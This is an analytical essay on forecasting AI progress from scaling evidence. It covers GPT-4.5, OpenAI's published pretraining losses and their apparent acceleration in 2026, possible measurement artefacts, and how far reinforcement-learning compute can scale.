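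Stronger evidence came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the losses of its base models. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4.5 scored about as well as GPT-5.5, a model from more than a year later. GPT-4.5 was unusually good at predicting text for its time, and the disappointment was mostly about something other than pretraining.

### Llama 4 Behemoth and Grok 4

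Much less is known about Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in Meta's Llama 4 family. According to a footnote in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly outperform competitors' best models. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less compute than that.

Behemoth is weaker evidence about scaling than GPT-4.5. A benchmark comparison with other companies' models reflects differences in data, methods and later training as well as compute, and Meta has not published a series of losses that would show whether Behemoth's pretraining went as planned. Counting Behemoth as a second independent failure of the scaling law would be a mistake, because nobody outside Meta knows whether the law failed.

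xAI's Grok 4 raises the same difficulty. It was pretrained on an exceptionally large scale, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suspects that xAI "kind of tried to brute force" its way there, as he says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. If so, the compute worked normally and xAI lacked the efficient methods that its competitors had.

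### Seven explanations and how to tell them apart

"Diminishing returns" can refer to the scaling law's own prediction that each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about 30% less than the last. It can also mean returns that fall below that prediction, which would be bad news for scaling.

| Explanation | What would support it | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns below the scaling law | Loss above the curve from smaller runs, even with good data and no faults | Chen denies it, and the published losses give it little support |
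| Too little good data | Small models also stall on the same repeated or synthetic text, and recover with new text | Employees reported trouble, but not how much it cost |
| Engineering faults | Small runs go well and the large one doesn't; a repeat at the same scale does better | No direct evidence in the launch documents |
| Missing post-training | Loss on the curve, weak scores, then a large gain when the developer trains the same base model to reason | Plausible, but OpenAI released no such version |
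| Cost of serving | Good scores, a high price and early withdrawal | Strong support |
| A cheaper method | Smaller models with more post-training do better | Strong support in mathematics, mixed in coding |
| Inflated expectations | The result matches a forecast written beforehand, but people compare it with a larger earlier step | Strong support |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they have different consequences for a timeline. An engineering fault delays progress until somebody fixes it. A shortage of good text could limit every later run, unless developers find other data. If customers expected too much, a forecaster who used the scaling law has no reason to change their timeline.

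You can't tell a data shortage from an engineering fault by loss figures alone, because both leave the model's loss above the predicted curve. The useful evidence comes from small experiments on the same data, but laboratories seldom publish these. Outsiders usually have to wait for the next large model to see whether the problem recurs.

Competition from reasoning techniques was probably the main reason GPT-4.5 disappointed. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. With the reasoning techniques that appeared around September 2024, the developer could reach the same performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch warns that the saving is a rough estimate and varies by benchmark, and the figures exclude the cost of experiments.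 Still, by this estimate, the new techniques were worth about as much as the tenfold increase in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5.

OpenAI could in principle have had both gains by training GPT-4.5 to reason. But reinforcement learning requires running the model over and over, and Epoch thinks that doing this with GPT-4.5 would have taken too many chips and too much time when Anthropic was beating OpenAI at coding. So OpenAI used a smaller model for GPT-5. The Algorithmic Bridge had predicted that GPT-4.5 would be the basis for GPT-5. That seems to have been wrong in the direct sense, though OpenAI may have used GPT-4.5's output to train smaller models.

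Both sides can use this gap in the evidence. An optimist can argue that GPT-4.5's real value never became visible because reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, a claim for which tmychow cites open-source experiments. A sceptic can answer that the laboratory had every reason to show off a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5 but chose not to build one, and that a scaling law matters little if following it produces something too expensive to sell. The sceptic is right about cost in 2025, but that depends on chip prices and on how much cheap improvement remains elsewhere, both of which can change while the scaling law stays the same.

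### The case that pretraining had only paused

In autumn 2025, several analysts argued that those two conditions had caused a pause in the growth of pretraining and that it would resume.

The hardware argument is that a full-sized GPT-5 run would have left OpenAI with little compute for experiments. Previous whole-number GPT models had used about 100 times the compute of their predecessors, which would have meant a run of over 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, GPT-4 was trained on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. By tmychow's estimate of GPT-4's compute, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is 40 times larger, so it would take a million A100s, or roughly 330,000 of the newer H100s, which are about three times as good. Josh You of Epoch AI gave a minimum of 200,000 and said the true figure was probably higher. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000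 chips of all kinds at the start of 2025, and by one estimate 44% of its compute went to serving users. A full-sized run would have taken most or all of the rest for three months.

Growth at the old rate was also unsustainable. A hundredfold increase every two years requires multiplying capacity by ten each year. You thought a hundredfold increase every three years, which requires multiplying it by nearly five each year, might be feasible.

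The economic argument was that laboratories would have been foolish to spend the money on pretraining while post-training was so cheap, but that it wouldn't stay cheap. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of the pretraining budget, it would match that budget after eight months, and tripling it again would then cost about as much as tripling the pretraining. Serving costs are another reason to spend more on pretraining. tmychow expected that a larger model would at some point be cheaper to run because it would need fewer reasoning tokens per answer.

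Epoch acknowledged that shortages of good text or reinforcement-learning tasks might prevent a return to faster growth. More generally, people can explain away any number of disappointing models as "only a pause". The argument was useful because its supporters committed to predictions. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. Josh You didn't expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

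Pretraining did start improving again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. That is strong evidence against the view that GPT-4.5 marked the end of progress in pretraining. It doesn't confirm that hardware and economics caused the pause, because OpenAI published the losses without saying how much compute each model used. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a different history, in which OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems with a model codenamed Spud around March 2026. On that account, engineering and research problems had held pretraining back, and once OpenAI solved them, the unused chips let progress catch up quickly. Compute figures for the models before and after Spud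 would help show how much of the improvement came from larger runs.

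## Read published pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its base models since GPT-3.5. In an accompanying essay, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, called for developers to agree on limits to AI development based partly on this measure. Forecasters can also use the losses to track pretraining separately from the effects of later training.

### What OpenAI measured

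OpenAI tested every model on the same snapshot of company code, which it kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The score is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, the number of equally likely choices per token. Code is repetitive, so these losses are far lower than Chinchilla's 1.9 on general text and can't be meaningfully compared with it.

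| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft's own measurement) | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| The OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

thezvi describes where some of the other models fall on OpenAI's chart. GPT-5.2 is close to GPT-4, and GPT-5.5 is close to GPT-4.5. Loss started to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2, and an unreleased internal model is lower still.

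### The bend in February 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra and Denain published an analysis of the 13 models in the series. They plotted loss against release date and fitted two joined straight lines, leaving out the internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that and 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and just under one year at the new rate.

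The ratio of seven is less reliable than the new slope because it comes from dividing by a very small number. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which is roughly the whole fall along METR's earlier line (0.022 a year for three to four years). So most of the early progress was over by March 2023, and the base models OpenAI released after that hardly improved, except for GPT-4.5. OpenAI took between four months and a year to get from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, depending on which version of GPT-3.5 one counts, which gives a rate of 0.08 to 0.24 a year. The rate since February 2026 is within that range, so it may be no faster than OpenAI's pace in 2022 and 2023, even though it is seven times the average over a mostly flat period.

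The data after the bend also cover only nine months and a handful of models. A forecaster who extrapolates should use the slope of 0.156 with a wide margin of error, not the "seven times" figure.

### Why loss began to fall faster

OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and less to automation, though it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. This attribution is fairly credible because Pachocki warns in his essay about AI speeding up its own development, and a bigger role for automation would have strengthened his argument.

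gw, who attributes the bend to OpenAI's recovery from its failed attempts to scale up, argues that publicly known events explain most of it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw guesses that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, was behind OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. That would put five or six months between Spud and the later model. Outside estimates of how long the largest runs take are usually three or four months, so OpenAI had time for such a recovery.

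gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out of its analysis. It is a sensible place to start, since it doesn't require any new cause. The timing is slightly off, though. If the improvement began with GPT-5.3, whose coding version OpenAI launched in early February, it began before Spud.

The losses published so far can't settle the matter, but the explanations imply different things about 2027.

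| Explanation | Loss in 2027 | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI caught up after two years of failed attempts to scale | Falls more slowly once the backlog of research and spare chips is gone | Training compute for each model |
| AI systems do more of the research | Falls as fast or faster, even if compute grows no faster than before | Compute needed to reach a given loss, year by year |
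| OpenAI trained newer models on more code | Drops once on code, then returns to the old pace | The same models' losses on general text |

Raschka has asked for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. The dates when pretraining ended would also help, because varying delays before release can move a bend in the plot or sharpen it.

### GPT-4.5 again

The argument about GPT-4.5 would have gone differently if the chart had been public in February 2025. GPT-4.5 is the only much larger model OpenAI is known to have released between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and its loss was lower. That is hard to reconcile with the view that larger runs had stopped working.

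From 2023 to late 2025, the chart shows a plateau with one exception, though Raschka reads it as confirmation that pretraining never plateaued. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, but its base model was little better at predicting code. People who saw a plateau were partly right, but their mistake was to infer that AI as a whole had stalled. GPT-5.2 Pro scored about 29 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). Since the two generations had similar pretraining losses, nearly all of that gain must have come from post-training, inference compute and other factors that loss doesn't measure.

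GPT-4.5 also suggests that low loss on code doesn't guarantee strong coding ability. It predicted OpenAI's code unusually well for its time, but Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Predicting the next token of a finished program is a different task from writing a program that works, and a good base model may need a lot of further training before it can write one.

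The disappointing launch was therefore about as likely whether or not scaling still worked, so it should hardly have moved a timeline.

### Could the bend be an artefact?

The first technical worry is about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's switch from the cl100k tokenizer, which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used, to o200k for GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose two models predict a file equally well overall, but the old model's tokenizer splits it into 300 tokens and the new model's into 285. If the old model's loss is 0.91, its total loss is 300 × 0.91 = 273. The new model has the same total over fewer tokens, so its loss is 273/285 = 0.96. It would look worse by 0.05, or more than two years of progress at the pre-2026 rate, even though both models predict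 the file equally well.

Without a correction, the flat stretch after GPT-4 may hide some real improvement. If so, the old slope was steeper and the ratio is smaller than seven. This wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

The sample of code is also small, as OpenAI admits. This makes each loss less certain, but all the models are tested on the same code, so much of the error cancels when comparing them. Bias from an unrepresentative sample doesn't cancel. If the sample happens to contain too much of the kind of programming at which newer models improved most, the trend will be too steep.

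Leakage would be more serious. OpenAI kept this snapshot out of training, but later versions of the same programs, or public code that resembles them, could have entered the training data of newer models. There is no evidence that this happened. Microsoft's result is mild evidence against leakage as a full explanation, because MAI-2 reached 0.819 and presumably didn't train on OpenAI's private code, so a loss around 0.82 doesn't seem to require training on that code. The result can't rule out that leakage helped a model reach 0.76.

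Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, raised the most important objection in a post on X. According to Ivanov's summary in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, OpenAI measures loss on code, and recent models' training focuses more on code, so their losses would fall even if the models hadn't improved in general. Patel and Han (2026) treat the underlying problem as obvious in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained combinations of model designs and datasets from different years. Because the training data varied, they compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed dataset, and accepted more noise.

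Ivanov replies with data from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He measured their losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, using only material from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result hardly depended on which one he used. He concludes that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

This only partly answers Ord. Ivanov's models are from other developers, and losses on individual datasets correlated less well than losses on the mixes. Two measures can also correlate strongly across many models and still diverge for one company when it changes its training data. thezvi doubts that the shape of the chart is an artefact but accepts that it could be. OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the same models' losses on general text. It already concedes in a footnote that code is a poor test of GPT-2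 and GPT-3, given what they trained on.

Even if Ord is right, some of the gain is real. Raschka cites deciding how much code to put in the training mix as an example of the dull work that improves pretraining. A model that has learned more about code is more useful for programming and perhaps for AI research. But a forecaster would be wrong to assume the same improvement in law or medicine.

### The unknown floor

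OpenAI doesn't know the irreducible loss, or floor, for its code. Pachocki points out that as models approach this floor, progress will look slower, but each small drop in loss will correspond to a larger improvement in ability.

How impressive the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 was depends heavily on where the floor is. The table below uses three invented floors. Its last column uses the scaling law's rough rule that ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, though that rule is based on general text.

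| Assumed floor | Share of reducible loss removed between 0.91 and 0.76 | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 6 times |
| 0.50 | 37% | 19 times |
| 0.65 | 58% | about 260 times |

Converting OpenAI's published losses into a multiple of compute requires assuming a floor below which loss can't fall. That assumption largely determines the answer. Depending on the floor, the same losses fit a modest increase in compute or an enormous one. The floor also affects extrapolation. If it is 0.65, a loss of 0.76 can't keep falling at 0.156 a year for another full year.

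### Progress that loss doesn't register

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress loss misses because it leaves out reasoning and other gains from after pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted this equation:

ECI score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

He first adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient c, the number of ECI points that models gained per year at the same loss, came to 6.9, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models were gaining 13.3 points a year in total, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

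The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores, but newer models also tended to have lower loss, so it is hard to separate the effects of loss and date with only 19 models. The date term also captures everything else that changed over time, including any tuning towards benchmarks. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

As a crude check, the ECI scores of OpenAI's models rose by about 10.5 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, while pretraining loss changed little. This is faster than Ivanov's 6.9, but it includes the one-off jump when reasoning models arrived. Ivanov's figure excludes that jump because every model in his sample already reasons. Both figures imply that AI could keep improving on the ECI for some time if pretraining stopped. Ivanov draws the same lesson for Pachocki's proposal, arguing that a cap on perplexity could at most about halve the speed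 of progress if his estimate transfers.

OpenAI's ECI score has risen only slightly faster than before, which is surprising if pretraining suddenly began to improve seven times as fast. From GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score rose by about 12 points, or 16 a year, compared with a trend of 14 or 15 a year since late 2024. Perhaps gains from post-training slowed as those from pretraining grew, or developers haven't yet learned to make full use of the new base models. Or the improvement in pretraining may be concentrated in code, as Ord suspects. A forecaster who already follows the ECI shouldn't add a second large update for the loss figures, because they are better evidence about whether the trend can continue than about how fast it has been going.

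### Comparing laboratories

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded to OpenAI's post by reporting that MAI-2 Base has a loss of 0.819 on the same test set. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, he says this is in the same ballpark as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is unusually direct because Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the data and MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer. At the new rate of 0.156 a year, the gap between 0.819 and 0.76 is about four and a half months of pretraining progress. That doesn't mean Microsoft's finished products are four and a half months behind, because the figure leaves out post-training.

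Other laboratories use other tokenizers, so Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The number of bytes in a file is the same whatever the tokenizer. In the earlier example, if the file is 1,000 bytes long, both models score 273 / (0.693 × 1,000) = 0.39 bits per byte, which removes the false difference between them. But a laboratory that trains on more code will still do better on code, so a fair comparison needs several kinds of text that no participant has trained on. Suleyman accepts that laboratories will need different test sets, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's is a special case.

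Anthropic and Google hadn't published comparable figures when thezvi called on them to do so. Anthropic's silence is poor evidence about its models because the company had just gone public and was in a legally sensitive quiet period until 14 December. As thezvi notes, investors could ask why a number published during that period wasn't in the registration statement. Nathan Calvin suspects that the unredacted version of METR's study of Anthropic contains the company's pretraining losses, but he has no inside information. Even without a common test set, a series of losses from Anthropic would show whether its trend also bent in 2026. If it did, OpenAI's recovery from its own failed runs would be a less complete explanation of the bend.

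Published losses may become less reliable if developers adopt Pachocki's limits. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a cap would be good, though not as good as other ways of slowing development, and warn that developers could game it. An extremely capable model could have infinite perplexity on text containing the letter Z if it gave zero probability to every token with a Z in it. Other versions of this trick, cruder or subtler, would also raise the measured loss. OpenAI has so far had reason to make its losses as low as possible, so its published losses are probably free of this distortion.

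### Do loss thresholds predict new abilities?

Pachocki connects levels of loss with abilities. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could use chain-of-thought reasoning productively. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to answer open questions that OpenAI's staff had long thought about.

He made all these connections afterwards, and he stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, says in thezvi's roundup that nobody on Earth had predicted it. When loss falls steadily and new abilities keep appearing, anyone can pair them up later. thezvi also questions whether the lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

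Two comparisons on the chart seem to conflict with a simple loss threshold. GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 but was a far less capable product, and GPT-5.2 could do much that GPT-4 couldn't at nearly the same loss. Pachocki explains both by claiming that pretraining creates latent abilities, which developers bring out later, as they did when they turned GPT-4's ability to use chains of thought into reasoning models. This is plausible, but it makes the threshold claim hard to refute, because one can always say that a missing ability only needs the right training. A fair test would be to give GPT-4.5's base model the same post-training as GPT-5.5 and see whether they end up equally capable.

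Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki also expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, a laboratory at 0.76 would reach that range in about five to six months, while at the old rate it would need roughly three years. He says he doesn't know what the capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them, so almost any impressive result in 2027 could count as confirming his prediction.

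More specifically, he suggests that AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He admits that deep learning depends more on experiments, which take chips and time, whereas a proof needs only checking. But he argues that researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. A forecaster can test his suggestion by predicting now what OpenAI's loss will be at the end of 2027. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76 in November 2026, it will be about 0.59. A result well below that, measured on the same code and with the training compute disclosed, would be evidence for his view. A result near 0.70 would fit gw's account better, unless the loss turns out to be close to its floor.

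## Read a jump from reasoning and reinforcement learning

OpenAI's base models hardly improved at predicting code between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but its finished products improved enormously. One of the largest steps was o1, which scored 142.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in December 2024, 13.3 points more than the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released four weeks earlier. Epoch AI finds that models without a reasoning stage gain 6 points a year, so an improvement of that size would have taken them more than two years. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes the gain to a new training method, and OpenAI didn't need a much larger training run to get it.

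A forecaster has to decide whether a jump like this is a one-time gain or the start of a faster trend. That depends heavily on how much compute the new method already uses.

### How a model learns from checkable tasks

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical RL step. The model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 solutions to each, including its working. Each attempt gets a score, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then subtracts the average score for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. These numbers determine how much training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt's tokens. Habits such as checking a result become more common if attempts that include them succeed more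 often, so nobody has to show the model how to reason.

When all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 5%, the chance is 56%. A better base model can therefore learn from more of the hard problems. Easy problems stop being useful as the model improves, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop any problem that the model solves at least 90% of the time.

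In reinforcement learning (RL), a model may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether one answer was right. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as next-token prediction.

### Why the first increases are cheap

Suppose a developer has spent 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 unit on RL, and then repeatedly increases the RL tenfold.

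| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09 times |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of benchmark points, the first increase takes almost no compute, while the fourth takes about nine times as much as the first three combined. Later increases also take longer. A developer can multiply a small compute budget by ten in a few months by moving chips from other work, but once the budget uses most of the company's chips, it can grow only as fast as the company gets new ones.

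Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* made this argument in May 2025. OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1, with ten times as much reasoning training. At that pace, RL compute would grow 1,000-fold a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold. Once RL compute reached the limit set by total training compute, its growth would slow to that fourfold rate, which is about a fifth as fast on a log scale.

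The public figures behind this argument are now history:

- **o1 and o3.** OpenAI published a chart of scores against compute but no absolute amounts. Epoch infers that the chart shows RL compute alone. An early version of o1, with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, scored about 25% on the AIME mathematics test, which would be very unlikely if that were all the training it had received.
- **DeepSeek-R1, January 2025.** Epoch estimates about 6 × 10²³ FLOP of RL, or 20% of the compute for pretraining its base model. Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero, a closely related model. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* puts the cost of R1's RL at about $1 million, when leading laboratories often spent tens of millions on pretraining.
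- **Grok 4, July 2025.** Ord reads a chart in xAI's launch video as showing about as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

The two DeepSeek estimates differ by a factor of five, even though DeepSeek disclosed more than most developers. You can't infer a model's RL compute from its scores either. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored well with RL that used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining, but it had first learned from reasoning that o3-mini wrote.

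In spring 2025 the largest training runs used over 10²⁶ FLOP, a little more than two tenfold increases above the compute used for R1's RL. At three to five months per tenfold increase, RL compute would catch up in about 7 to 11 months. In November 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close to that point. No public figure appears to exist for the RL compute of any leading 2026 model, so outsiders can't confirm that the companies have reached it.

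Grok 4 is an early, imperfect test of whether scaling up RL produces a jump. xAI used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but Grok 4 scored 146.9 on the ECI, two points below the trend and about the same as o3, which was three months older. xAI may have used its compute poorly.

### What an S-curve can predict

Khatri and colleagues wanted to forecast the result of a long RL run from its early stages. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

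R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after compute C, and R₀ is its starting share. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

In a hypothetical run with R₀ = 20%, A = 60% and B = 2, the model scores 28% at half of C_mid. Successive doublings of compute raise the score to 40%, 52%, 57.6% and 59.4%. The first two doublings add 12 points each, so the middle of the curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale. Someone who saw only the first three scores would have no warning of the plateau at 60%.

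The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). In most experiments, the team trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores followed the prediction closely. With a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000.

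The best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of about 0.02 across three repeated runs. This is not a ceiling for RL in general. In one experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer answers also raised it. Scout outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, so a promising early result can mislead the developer as well as outsiders.

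In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such forecasts carry over to other subjects. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to two runs, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended training to almost twice the compute, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened out, as the S-curve predicted. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

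These studies support forecasts for the same model and recipe at two or three times the compute. Forecasters of transformative AI need to know what happens at 10 or 1,000 times that compute, with better recipes and on different work. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no scaling laws hold for arbitrary RL environments. When a developer publishes a straight line, as Cheng and colleagues say Meta did for its Muse Spark model in April 2026, it is evidence that RL was still working at that scale, but not that the plateau is far away.

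### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Ord starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In one, using 100 times as much inference compute raises the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times as much RL compute raises it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. This fits a later chart, in which the score rose from 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold between an early version of o1 and the final o3. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in RL compute helps about as much as a threefold increase in inference compute.

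He also argues that RL helps mostly by letting models use longer reasoning. He compares Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with Sonnet 3.6, its likely base. With answers of the same length, Sonnet 3.7 is only slightly better. But it can productively use answers about 30 times as long, which accounts for most of the gain. The longer answers also make every query more expensive.

Ord's most pessimistic estimate is of how much RL must grow to match a whole GPT generation, each of which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Two earlier studies suggest that matching 100 times as much training takes 1,000 times as much inference. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, it would have to grow a millionfold. Ord estimates that by November 2025 developers had already increased RL about that much while at most doubling their total training costs. Another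 millionfold increase would multiply the total by a million. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps after GPT-5 before RL could no longer be scaled cheaply.

### Which parts survive

The budget arithmetic still holds because it doesn't depend on any benchmark. Once RL uses most of the budget, a tenfold increase in RL requires a nearly tenfold increase in the total budget.

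The 10,000-fold figure is much less certain because it comes from a few points on charts for a single mathematics competition. As a further check, Ord notes that o3 uses about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score, which is what he would expect if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so the tenfold figure is an assumption, and the check shows only that the token counts are consistent with it. The millionfold figure is even less certain because it combines several rough exchange rates, one of them from a study of board games.

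Better methods could also change the slope. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that Khatri and colleagues' recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold steps needed, so if the same improvement applied to Ord's charts, his 10,000 would become 100 and RL would match inference. Epoch cautions that the recipe's results come from a much smaller scale than o1 and o3. Still, Ord's extrapolation assumes that companies won't find a better method, though they have a strong incentive to look for one if the current method is too expensive.

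The weakest claim is that longer reasoning imposes a lasting cost. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell to about a third in eight months, a rate equivalent to falling to a fifth in a year. At the fastest rate Epoch considers, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Epoch concedes that small models trained to imitate larger ones are often brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so costs for real work may fall more slowly.

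Ord also examined the cost of running models on METR's tasks, but only for models that were the best available when they came out, so his analysis leaves out these later price cuts. Rising cost per task is also hard to interpret because the tasks are getting longer. Epoch credits Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with pointing out that the cost should be compared with what a person would charge.

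For example, suppose a person costs $100 an hour. An older model completes one-hour tasks for $5, and a newer one completes four-hour tasks for $20. The newer model costs four times as much per task, but both cost 5% of the human price, so the longer tasks are just as worth automating. If the newer model needed $200 for a four-hour task, it would cost 50% of the human price, and another gain of the same kind would make it more expensive than a person. Only the second case supports Ord's worry. The comparison is easiest for well-specified tasks. On vaguer work, a model may spend much of its budget on approaches that an experienced employee would rule out immediately.

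Ord's argument is therefore a good reason not to extrapolate the RL growth of 2024 and 2025, and to expect new abilities to be expensive at first. It doesn't show that gains from RL are nearly over.

### Was the speed-up a one-off?

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, uses the limit on RL compute to forecast that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when RL takes up a sizeable share of compute. METR's time horizon had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2024, compared with every seven months before that. On this view, RL's catch-up with pretraining produces a one-time gain, after which the old pace returns.

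Two years at double speed cover four years of the old trend, so the models end up two years ahead, with time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have had. This makes a large difference to forecasts. Consider a milestone that was ten years away, at the old pace, at the start of 2024:

| Pace of progress | Year the milestone arrives |
|---|---|
| No speed-up | 2034 |
| Double speed for two years, then the old pace | 2032 |
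| Double speed throughout | 2029 |

So far the ECI shows no sign of a slowdown in 2026. The record rose at 12.6 points a year from o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, then at about 16 points a year until GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If progress had returned to 6 points a year after GPT-5.2 Pro, the record in September would have been about 159 instead of Astra's 167.

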